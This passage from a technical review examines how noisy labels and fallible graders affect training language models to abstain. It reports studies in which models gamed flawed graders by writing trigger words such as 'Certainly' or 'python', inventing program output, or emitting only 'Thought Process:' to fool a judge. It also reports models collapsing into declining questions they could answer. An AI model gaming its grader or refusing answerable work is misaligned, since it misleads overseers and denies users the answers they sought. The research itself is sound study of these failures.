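| All noisy labels | 68.7% | 77.7% |
| All noisy labels, 20 of them corrected | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Distilled examples only | 64.5% | 82.2% |
| Distilled examples and 20 correct labels | 75.6% | 83.2% |
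| All correct labels | 83.1% | 98.1% |

On UCI Image, filtering alone did worse than training on all the noisy labels, but adding 20 correct labels from the excluded region raised the result by 11 points. On the digits, filtering alone gave most of the gain, likely because 6s and 8s are easy to separate, so few images lie near the boundary. A language model's knowledge is probably more like UCI Image.

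Two assumptions make the method harder to apply to honesty labels. The proof requires the two error rates to sum to less than one on every question, and a single wrong answer key violates that condition. Cheng and colleagues also assume that a person supplies the best classifier's label. Near the boundary, one graded answer does not reliably indicate that label, so an expert would have to grade many answers to each question.

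### When keeping easy examples is the best choice

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) uses a simplified model to study whether it makes sense to discard examples near the boundary between classes. Examples are random points in a high-dimensional space, and a hyperplane (a flat surface) separates the two true classes. The supervisor labels the examples using a tilted version of that hyperplane, so its errors are most common near the true boundary. A separate selector keeps a fixed share of the examples based on their distance from its own hyperplane.

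They prove that with plentiful data and a nearly perfect selector, keeping the easy examples, those far from the boundary, gives the lowest error if the supervisor is poor, while keeping the hard ones is best if the supervisor is also nearly perfect. An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed the same pattern. Keeping easy examples worked better when the model that supplied the labels had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

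This supports dropping examples near the boundary when their labels are bad, provided that the selector can already locate the boundary. A developer with such a selector could use it to decide when the model should abstain. The theorem also compares only filters that keep the same share of the data, and keeping everything may be better. Dohmatob and colleagues simulated keeping hard examples, a random subset, or all the data. Using all the data gave the lowest error in three of four settings, including both settings with a poor supervisor.

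Results from mathematical reasoning also suggest that hard questions need more data. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7%, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 scored 53.3%. But on the hardest AIME questions, scores rose from 28% with 1,000 examples to 65% with a million. The training sets in the second comparison came from different sources, so size may not be the only cause.

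### Filtering by certainty

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced CRaFT, an early filter designed for abstention, in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They report that the basic recipe lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%, and they attribute the drop to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

The first arises when two questions have very similar representations inside the model but opposite labels. The second arises because training changes what the model can do. After brief fine-tuning on questions it already answered well, the model improved on 69% of the multiple-choice questions where its success probability had been below one half. Many "I don't know" labels were therefore out of date before abstention training began.

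CRaFT draws ten answers per question from the model and measures what share are right and how similar the answers are. Among questions the model usually gets right, it keeps those with the most similar answers. Among those the model usually gets wrong, it first removes any on which the model improved during a short round of fine-tuning, then keeps those with the least similar answers. Zhu and colleagues report less over-abstention and better overall performance.

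The strict variant of R-Tuning keeps only questions whose ten answers all get the same grade. If the answer key is wrong and the model gives the same right answer ten times, the strict variant keeps the question, while CRaFT would tend to drop it. But CRaFT would also tend to drop a question on which the model gives the same false answer ten times, and abstention training should correct that kind of confident hallucination. The ten answers alone don't show whether the model or the key is wrong, because in both cases they are identical and marked wrong.

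### GeoDe: keeping what lies far from the boundary

An and colleagues select questions by the model's internal state instead of its answers. Their method, GeoDe, works as follows.

1. Have the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and grade the answers.
2. For each question, record the model's *hidden state* just before it starts to answer. This is a long list of numbers that the network computes as it reads the question.
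3. Train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether the answer will be right. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane.
4. Run the remaining questions, about 77,000, through the model and measure how far each hidden state lies from the hyperplane.
5. Keep the 25% that lie farthest away, on either side.
6. For questions on the "right" side, use the answer key's answer as the target. For the others, use "I don't know".
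7. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

In step 6 the probe supplies the honesty labels, so grading errors can enter only through the first 10,000 questions. The probe learns from the supervisor's marks, so its output estimates η̄, and the hyperplane is where that estimate equals one half. The questions farthest from the hyperplane have estimates closest to 0 or 1. GeoDe therefore resembles Cheng and colleagues' filter, but it keeps a fixed share of the questions instead of using limits on the error rates.

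The reliability score used by An and colleagues runs from 0 to 100 and is the harmonic mean of two other scores. One is for correctly answering the questions that the original model got right, and the other is for abstaining on those it got wrong. The table gives the reliability score for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on TriviaQA and tested on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries.

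| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest 25% (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle 25% | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest 25% | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Only questions with ten agreeing samples | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| No filter (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |

The order fits the theory, but the differences are small. Among the tenth of questions nearest the hyperplane, the probe was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet a model trained on the nearest quarter, with the probe's labels, scored only 4.4 points below the best one. The original model scored 63.2 when told it could abstain. Most of the improvement therefore comes from abstention training of any kind, and filtering adds 2.6 points over the unfiltered recipe. An and colleagues call the ambiguous region near the hyperplane the "core performance bottleneck", which seems too strong given these numbers.

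Keeping only questions whose ten sampled answers agree works nearly as well as GeoDe. On TriviaQA, it beat a version of GeoDe that reads the hidden state after the answer, which scored 75.6, and the two tied on Natural Questions. GeoDe's advantage is partly that its probe needs one pass per question instead of ten graded answers.

An and colleagues also varied the share of questions they kept. SciQ is a set of school science questions.

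| Share kept | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
| 12.5% | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 20.4 |
| 25% | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 20.9 |
| 75% | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 20.6 |

The strictest filter did far worse than no filter. An and colleagues attribute this to too little training data, since the filter kept only 6.25% of the questions, fewer than 5,000. The kind of questions it kept may also have contributed, because they were the most extreme ones and gave the model no example of a moderately hard question. The experiment changed the amount and the kind of data together, so it can't separate their effects.

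The gains differ between models and datasets. With Llama 3 8B, GeoDe beat R-Tuning by 3 to 5 points on all four tests. With Qwen3-8B, the gain was less than a point on SciQ and SimpleQA, and with the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, GeoDe was slightly worse on Natural Questions. GeoDe could also cause over-abstention. When each question came with a passage containing the answer, Qwen3-8B answered 71% correctly before training, 61% after R-Tuning and 52% after GeoDe. Its hallucination rate fell from 29% to 12% after R-Tuning and 9% after GeoDe. The version of GeoDe that uses the hidden state after the answer got 56% correct with the same 9% hallucination rate.

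It is also unclear how well GeoDe handles wrong labels, because An and colleagues never corrupted any on purpose. A question near the hyperplane may have a correct grade and a success probability near one half, so the gain could come from removing ambiguous questions instead of misgraded ones. GeoDe might also fail to remove systematic grading errors. If a string match kept rejecting correct names of Russian composers, the probe could learn to place questions about them far on the "wrong" side, and GeoDe would then keep those questions as clear examples of what the model doesn't know.

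A small model judged the answers in these tests, and a second small model agreed closely with it. They agreed least on SciQ, where some questions have several valid answers but the answer key lists only one. An and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they list larger models and longer reasoning as open questions.

### Trust functions

A filter can also be trained on examples with known answers to predict which of a supervisor's labels are reliable. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tried this in *Trust Functions*, with small language models as supervisors. The labels were the supervisors' answers to questions, and the students, mostly larger models, learned to reproduce them.

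The supervisor first answered questions from a source with a reliable key, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. A small neural network, the *trust function*, then learned to use the supervisor's hidden state at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was right. The trust function then scored the supervisor's answers to new questions without a key, and the student was trained on those with the highest scores.

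The next table shows how well this worked. Recovery is the student's improvement as a percentage of the improvement it would have made with correct labels, so 100% means the filtered labels worked as well as correct ones.

| Task | Kept labels that were right | Recovery without filter | Recovery with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 93–98% | 12–91% | 93–114% |
| Chess puzzles | 93–95% | 70–96% | 76–110% |
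| Competition mathematics | 68–73% | 73–85% | 89–93% |

The ranges cover different pairs of supervisor and student. In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.8% on a set of mathematics problems before training. Training it on unfiltered labels from a 1-billion-parameter model lowered its score to 43.0%. Training it on filtered labels instead raised its score to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with correct labels.

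Some of the labels counted as wrong were good. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a strong chess program to evaluate the kept moves that differed from the answer key, and many were better than the key's move. When they replaced those moves with the key's, the students did slightly worse. A filter that uses hidden states can therefore keep a right answer that the key counts as wrong.

The weak point is hard questions. On OMNI-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, only 69% of the labels that the filter kept from Qwen3-1.7B were right. A breakdown by difficulty, which uses a slightly stricter check, shows where the wrong ones were:

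| Difficulty | Problems | Kept | Kept labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 76% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 61% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 16% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

The two hardest groups contain two thirds of the problems but contributed only 51 of the 416 kept labels. The kept labels were also least accurate in these groups, where about 9 of the 51 were right. With Qwen3-8B, a stronger supervisor, about 40% of the kept labels in these groups were right.

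This also makes a guarantee on the overall error rate less useful. Uzunoğlu and colleagues show how to use a small set of checked labels to choose a score cut-off that keeps the share of wrong labels below a target, such as 10%. In chess, this kept 16% of the labels and met the target on new puzzles, although the formal guarantee failed once they accounted for having tried thousands of cut-offs. But even with an overall error rate of 10%, most labels on the few remaining hard questions could be wrong if the labels on easy questions are nearly perfect.

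Trust functions also fail when the task format changes. On multiple-choice tests, a trust function trained on MMLU scored a randomly chosen right label above a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time. One trained on chess did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer therefore needs reliable labels for questions of the same format, though those questions can be easier or come from another source.

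The study measured only accuracy, and its student models never learned to abstain. A trust score estimates the probability that an answer is right, so it could be used as an honesty label. But the low purity on hard mathematics suggests that such labels would mark many wrong answers as right on the questions where the model should learn to decline.

### Learning a boundary from examples on either side

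A model trained without the doubtful examples can learn what clear cases look like on each side of the boundary between answering and saying "I don't know", but it must generalize from them to the cases in between. How well this works depends on how filtering affects the remaining labels.

Suppose a single internal signal z determines the model's success probability through the logistic curve η = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the filter keeps only questions at z = −3 and z = 3. If it keeps their original labels, about 5% of the labels at z = −3 and 95% of those at z = 3 are "right", matching the success probabilities. A student that fits a logistic curve to these two points can correctly place η = 0.75 at z = 1.1. The supervisor could misgrade half the questions in the middle without doing harm, because the filter removes those labels before the student is trained.

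GeoDe discards this information because it gives every question on one side the same target. The student is then trained toward 0% at z = −3 and 100% at z = 3, and any sufficiently steep curve between those points fits. The student could therefore switch from abstaining to answering at any success probability from 5% to 95%. Requiring ten agreeing samples has nearly the same effect.

The mix of training examples seems to affect the threshold at which a model switches between answering and saying "I don't know". An and colleagues trained models on 20,000 examples and varied the share that had an answer as the target instead of "I don't know". As that share rose, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones, especially on TriviaQA and SciQ. A filter could therefore shift the threshold by accident if it removes more examples of one kind than the other.

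Neither GeoDe nor the trust functions were tested with different penalties for a wrong answer. A developer who wants a threshold of 0.75 could set the probe's cut-off at an estimated success probability of 0.75 and measure distance from that cut-off. But the probe estimates η̄, so its cut-off needs the same correction for grading errors as any other. The cheapest safeguard may be to use a small number of carefully checked labels from the region that the filter leaves out, as Cheng and colleagues did. For abstention, each of those labels would have to summarise many graded answers to the same question.

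## What happens when a reward is paid by a fallible grader?

A fallible grader can train a model to bluff or to decline questions it would have answered correctly. The result depends on which way the grader errs and on whether the model can cause the errors. The labels in fine-tuning are fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new answers and training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so some errors become more frequent as training goes on.

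### How GRPO uses the grades

Most open reasoning models learned with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) or a close variant. It works as follows.

1. Sample a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. Have the grader score each one.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score. The difference is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less so.

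Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all the answers in a group have the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

A common reward scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Suppose a group of eight responses contains four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. At λ = 1 the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75, each wrong one −1.25 and each abstention −0.25. The advantages of the six answers sum to +0.5, so the update favours answering. At λ = 3 the average reward is −0.25 and the six advantages sum to −0.5, so the update favours abstaining.

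Let p now be the share of the model's attempts that are right, averaged over the training questions. By Chow's rule, applied to the model as a whole and solved for the penalty, training favours answering as long as

λ < p / (1 − p).

### A limit on the penalty

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the limit on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, got 70.1% of its attempts right before training, so the limit was 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties.

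| Penalty λ | Multiple of the limit | Accuracy at which answering pays | Held-out problems declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training.

By the simple formula, the run at 1.25 times the limit should also have ended in abstention, but the model improved. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the problems it attempted passed 75%, and from then on answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining. At four times the limit, the model needed 90% accuracy but had reached only 77% to 80% when it stopped attempting problems. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving and giving up. Once a model stops attempting problems, it has no right answers left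 to reinforce.

These six runs used one small model, and they show only that the real switch lies between 1.25 and 4 times the predicted limit. The formula looks more reliable for identifying runs that are safe from collapse than for predicting the exact threshold. Across seven settings, including logic puzzles and code, no run collapsed if the honest attempt initially earned more reward than the alternative.

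They also left out the division by the standard deviation, and that division can change the threshold. If a group has one attempt and seven abstentions, dividing makes the attempt's advantage the same size whether it is right or wrong, with only the sign changing, so λ cancels. The effective penalty is then 1 and the threshold 0.5, a result that Bottman and Oblomkov credit to Che and colleagues. A developer who sets λ = 3 in standard GRPO may therefore not get a threshold of 0.75.

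### Why an update on one question moves the others

A model can learn to decline problems it always solves, even though it is rewarded for answering them, because all questions share the same parameters. Updates from other questions can therefore make it more likely to decline these too.

Let h be the model's probability of attempting a question. In Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis, adapted here to the abstention reward, the group of answers to that question pushes towards attempting with an expected strength proportional to

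h(1 − h) · [(1 + λ) · η(x) − λ].

The bracket is the expected gain from answering. The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model is undecided and falls to zero when it always answers or always abstains. We find how the model's behaviour changes on another question by adding up the pushes from every question in the batch, each multiplied by the inner product of that question's gradient with the other question's gradient. The inner product measures how much a parameter change that encourages an attempt on one question also encourages an attempt on the other.

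They measured these inner products on the logic and code tasks, between items with opposite correct verdicts. An update from an item with the opposite correct verdict moved the model's verdict 0.89 to 1.03 times as far as an update from an item with the same correct verdict, so the model was adjusting something close to a single shared bias. They didn't measure this on GSM8K, but such a bias would explain the result there.

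Suppose a model answers half its training questions with a success probability of 0.95 and the other half with 0.6. At λ = 3, the brackets are 0.8 and −0.6. If the model starts with the same probability of attempting each question and every update changes that probability equally for all questions, the positive sum means it learns to attempt everything, although it should decline the harder half. At λ = 4, the brackets are 0.75 and −1, so it learns to decline everything. The switch happens at λ = 3.44, the limit for the average success probability of 0.775.

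In real training, the model is a little more selective than that. In the run at 1.25 times the limit, it declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight samples and 1% of the rest.

This kind of collapse need not erase the model's knowledge. The logic task is to determine whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Claiming that it does follow earns 1 point with a valid proof and 0.6 points without one. Claiming that it does not follow earns points only if the model also gives a complete list of what does follow. When the reward for unproved claims was too high relative to the reward for a valid list, the model learned to claim that nearly everything followed. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the model's internal state before training, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. The probe still ranked a randomly chosen true claim above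 a randomly chosen false one 92% to 99% of the time.

With its original cut-off, however, the same probe classified 55% to 98% of the false claims as true. Training had kept the questions in the same order but shifted them all relative to the cut-off. In the theory, label errors can similarly shift the threshold without changing the ranking. The researchers fitted the probe only on the logic task. If the result carries over to abstention, a model that declines everything may still have an internal signal for which questions it could answer.

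### The limit with a faulty grader

All of these runs on GSM8K used reference answers, so the effect of a faulty grader described here is calculated rather than measured. With a faulty grader, training compares λ with the share of answers the grader marks right, p̄ = (1 − ρ₁)p + ρ₋₁(1 − p), where ρ₁ is the false rejection rate and ρ₋₁ the false acceptance rate. The limit becomes p̄/(1 − p̄).

If the same model, with p = 0.701, is trained with a grader that rejects 49% of right answers, the rate reported for the hardest quarter of problems, the share of its answers marked right falls to 0.51 · 0.701 = 0.36. The limit on the penalty then falls from 2.34 to 0.56. At a penalty of 1, an attempt would score 0.40 points on average if graded correctly, but this grader gives it −0.28, so the model would learn to say "I don't know" to problems it solves 70% of the time.

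GSM8K is easy and has an answer key, so 49% is far too pessimistic for a rule-based checker there. Developers without a key sometimes use a reward model, a language model trained to score answers. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates of two reward models on GSM8K, using right answers and deliberately corrupted ones. Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two other graders on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The table applies all these rates to the same hypothetical student.

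| Grader | False acceptances | False rejections | Graded share of right answers | Limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.70 | 2.34 |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.63 | 1.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data, GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.54 | 1.17 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.43 | 0.76 |
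| Illustration above | 0% | 49% | 0.36 | 0.56 |

At a penalty of 1, AceMath-7B-RM would teach this student to abstain, even though it almost never accepts a wrong answer, which seems desirable in a grader meant to prevent bluffing. The judge in the second row makes many more errors than the rule-based checker but hardly changes the limit, because its two kinds of error happen to cancel at this student's accuracy. They would not cancel for a much weaker or stronger student.

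Grading errors also raise the accuracy a student needs before it gets more reward from answering than from abstaining. With AceMath-7B-RM as the grader and a penalty of λ = 1 for answers graded wrong, the student would have to raise its accuracy from 70% to 82%. If the grader rejects 49% of correct answers and the penalty is above 1.04, even a student that is always right would do better on average by abstaining.

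Even if the errors fall only on the hard questions, the shared bias spreads their effect to the easier ones. In the earlier example, the model had success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6. If the grader is perfect on the easier half but rejects 49% of right answers on the harder half, the graded success probability on the harder half is 0.31, the average is 0.63, and the limit drops from 3.44 to 1.69. At λ = 3, the model would learn to decline the easier half as well, even though every grade there was correct.

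### Random errors

The literature on noisy rewards reaches more optimistic conclusions than this calculation, but most of it concerns training for accuracy, without the option to abstain. If grading errors depend only on whether an answer is right, a wrong answer has an expected grade of ρ₋₁ and a right one 1 − ρ₁. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only the difference between the two matters. Gupta and Joshi explain that this difference, 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁, when positive, scales the signal without changing its direction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) accordingly predicts that the model learns more slowly if the difference is positive, learns nothing if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative.

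This argument fails for abstentions, because the grader never scores them. "I don't know" earns exactly 0, while the reward for each attempt includes the grader's average error. Subtracting the group's average reward can't remove that error, because it affects only the attempts. Random grading errors that would only slow down ordinary training can therefore reverse the choice between answering and abstaining.

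Even without abstention, the tolerance for random errors has limits. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In the code experiments by Rad and colleagues, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same scaling factor. At a factor of 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances, 16.0 when most were false rejections, and 20.8 without errors.

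More compute doesn't reliably compensate for grading errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports GRPO runs on GSM8K with two small Qwen2.5 models and injected errors, in which the accuracy gap persisted even with many more sampled answers per question. El Mansouri and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, and when that penalty is fixed, a weaker signal lowers the final success probability and doesn't just slow training.

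### Wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied an error that recurs each time the same question is graded. Earlier researchers had built a dataset that used a model's wrong answers to mathematics problems as the answer key, and had found that a model trained on such keys did almost as well as one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset and found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right, because the reference answer was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer. They removed those keys and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures of the remaining wrong keys and correct ones.

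Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. With all keys wrong, the model received 149% more reward during training than with correct keys. The wrong keys were mistakes it was already likely to make, so it matched them easily and soon stopped exploring other answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". When they sampled several answers per problem, the trained model was less likely than the original to produce a correct one.

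Zhu and Kang also tried random integers as answer keys, and the model's accuracy fell below its starting level. The two kinds of wrong key should have opposite effects on abstention, although they did not test this. A model almost never matches a random key, so it would score higher by declining the question. A key that repeats the model's most common mistake rewards it for being confidently wrong, so it would lose points by abstaining. A stricter penalty for wrong answers wouldn't help with the second kind, since the grader marks the mistake as right.

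Human errors were also harmful. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected set.

### Errors the model can trigger

The worst outcomes occur when the model can get wrong answers accepted by writing them in a certain way. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into an otherwise perfect grader for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

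In one experiment, the grader accepted any output that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum properly, but accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under correct grading. Learning stops once every answer in a group earns the full reward, because the advantages are then zero. In another experiment, the word was "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write program code and make up its output instead of doing the calculation. For the sum above, it reported −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637.

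The grader's error rate before training did not predict these results. A trigger that is rare in the model's initial answers can still come to dominate its later ones if the reward is high enough when the trigger appears. The model did not exploit a version of the trigger that worked only half the time.

False rejections were less harmful in these experiments. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain mathematical format, the models stopped using that format and still reached nearly the same accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, models even answered in Chinese to get past a grader that rejected English.

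A model that is allowed to abstain can say "I don't know", which is easier than finding a format that passes. If it starts abstaining first, it will never find the format. False rejections may therefore be more dangerous in abstention training than this evidence suggests. False acceptances that the model can trigger discourage abstaining instead. As the model uses the trigger more often, p̄ approaches 1, the limit p̄/(1 − p̄) grows without bound, and no penalty makes abstaining worthwhile.

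The problem extends beyond artificial graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language-model judge that could be fooled by stock openings. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Occasional correct grading helps only partly. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, correct grading on every tenth step was enough for the model to improve late instead of plateauing. Preventing collapse required correct grading on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

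Other false acceptances don't spread because the model has no way to seek them out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied program tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these false acceptances raised the training reward by about 8 points, left accuracy on new problems practically unchanged, and did not spread over 800 steps of training. This result is reassuring about accuracy but provides little evidence about honesty, because a model rewarded for some wrong programs could become more likely to submit others without its accuracy changing.

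### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, a developer can correct the reward before GRPO uses it. The correction that El Mansouri and colleagues use replaces each grade (1 or 0) with

(grade − ρ₋₁) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁),

which on average equals the grade a perfect grader would give. It is the reinforcement-learning version of backward correction. With the error rates of AceMath-7B-RM, an accepted answer counts as 1.67 and a rejected one as −0.03.

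Correcting the grades for the grader's errors has less effect in ordinary training than it seems to. GRPO already subtracts the average grade, so the correction only increases the scale of the result. Egashira and colleagues remark that one such correction amounts to a change in the learning rate. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the change in scale cancels out. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore correct the standard deviation too. With one reward model on GSM8K, a small Qwen3 model scored 76.5% without any correction, 72.8% with corrected grades alone and 79.1% with both corrections.

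The correction should help more with abstention, because it also removes the offset between graded attempts and ungraded abstentions. With AceMath-7B-RM and λ = 1 again, the corrected reward would be 2.33 points for an accepted answer and −1.07 for a rejected one, which averages to 0.40 for the student with p = 0.701. That average equals the true expected value of an attempt, so the limit returns to 2.34. El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction only on ordinary mathematics and coding tasks.

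Models trained with fallible graders still improved, but the gains were uneven. With AceMath-7B-RM as the grader, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 52.5% to 59.2% on GSM8K. With artificial grading errors of 30% false acceptances and 40% false rejections, Qwen3-4B improved from 24.9% to 31.6% on a harder set of problems, still far below the 52.2% it reached with correct grades.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a backward correction and a forward one that needs only the false rejection rate. They estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi put the gains with real graders at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

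Zhu and Kang then tried the forward correction on their wrong answer keys and gave it the true noise rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate. With half the keys wrong, it did no better than plain GRPO. On the database task, models trained with it stayed 5 to 16 points behind those trained on corrected examples. (They did not test the method of El Mansouri and colleagues.)

The failure isn't surprising, because rescaling every grade in the dataset by the same factor doesn't change which answers score higher. An error rate of 50% can mean that the grader has a 50% chance of misgrading each answer, or that half the questions have wrong keys and the rest have correct ones. In the second case, no single question has an error rate of 50%. GRPO compares answers to the same question, and when the key is wrong, every right answer scores below a mistake that matches the key, both before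 and after rescaling.

A milder version of the problem occurs when the grader's error rates rise with difficulty. In the example with success probabilities of 0.95 on the easier half of the questions and 0.6 on the harder half, and false rejection rates of 0.6% and 49%, the grader rejects 19% of all right answers. Correcting every grade for that average restores the overall success rate of 0.775, so a model that treats all questions alike would get the right limit. But the harder half would appear to have a success probability of 0.38, and the easier half an impossible 1.17. Once the model can tell the halves apart, a penalty of 1 teaches it to decline the harder half, which it should answer. El Mansouri and colleagues leave error rates that depend on difficulty to future work. A developer could estimate these rates by having experts regrade some answers at each level of difficulty. This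 would help if the grader is too strict on hard questions, but not if the answer keys are wrong, because finding those errors requires checking the keys.

### The abstention rewards of 2026

Several groups proposed new abstention rewards in 2026. In Bottman and Oblomkov's overview, the proposals differ mainly in how they set the payment for "I don't know" and when they change it:

- *KARL* separates a stage of exploration from a later stage that calibrates abstention, because a fixed three-way reward had locked in early over-abstention.
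- Pan and colleagues derive the payment from the model's own sampled accuracy, and add it after GRPO has normalised the scores so that it doesn't affect the group's average.
- Arora and colleagues include a version that keeps the payment for a safe fallback at a fixed multiple of the model's current success rate.
- Damani and colleagues have the model state its confidence, and subtract the squared difference between that confidence and the grade.

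The grader's errors affect all of these rewards, though not equally. The squared difference between stated confidence and the grade is smallest on average when the confidence equals the graded success probability η̄, so a strict grader would produce an underconfident model. A reward for abstaining that is tied to the average success rate is less sensitive to these errors. If the grader rejects the same share of right answers on every question, the measured success rate and the reward for abstaining shrink by the same factor, and the model's choice between answering and abstaining stays the same. If the grader rejects a larger share on hard questions, the reward for abstaining falls less than the measured success rate on those questions, and the model abstains on too many of them.

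Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a reward that clearly favors honest attempts, then making it stricter once the model's success rate is high enough. On the harder of their two logic tasks, three runs that followed this schedule never fell below 67% honest answers. Three runs that started with the stricter reward fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to between 20% and 47%. For abstention, this schedule would mean starting with a small λ and raising it later. The timing of the increase depends on the measured success rate, so a strict grader would delay it and a lenient one would trigger it too early.

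The schedule also depends on a grader that can tell good attempts from bad ones. As a control on the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the rate the original model would have earned. The lottery's two error rates, as defined above, add up to one. They compared nine pairs of runs in which the honest attempt initially received slightly too little reward. Five of the nine runs with the real checker recovered or stayed honest, but all nine with the lottery collapsed.

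They ran no such control for abstention, where all the grades came from GSM8K's answer key. Their brief overview of the field mentions no test of an abstention reward with a deliberately faulty grader, but one may exist.

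## Do strong students correct their supervisor's errors or copy them?

Strong students correct some of their supervisor's errors and copy others. In the best-known experiments, students trained on a weaker model's labels became more accurate than that model but repeated many of its mistakes, especially those that were easy to predict. Almost all of this evidence is about accuracy, and a student can correct every error that affects accuracy while still abstaining on the wrong questions.

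A student with unlimited labels and no prior knowledge would learn the graded success probability η̄, including the supervisor's errors. But a language model starts with a great deal of prior knowledge. If the supervisor marks a right answer wrong, that knowledge may still lead the model to rate the answer as correct, even after training on a few thousand labels. Researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalization* when a student becomes more accurate than its weaker supervisor.

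### A weak model supervises a strong one

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In its experiments, small language models stand in for the people and large ones for the future systems.

1. Fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, with correct labels. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half.
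3. Fine-tune a large model on the supervisor's labels. This model is the student.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, which shows what the student could have reached.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0%, and one that does as well as with correct labels scores 100%.

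Many of the labels were similar to honesty labels. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged whether a single proposed answer was right. But the proposed answers came from the dataset rather than the student, about half were right by design, and no model could abstain.

All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

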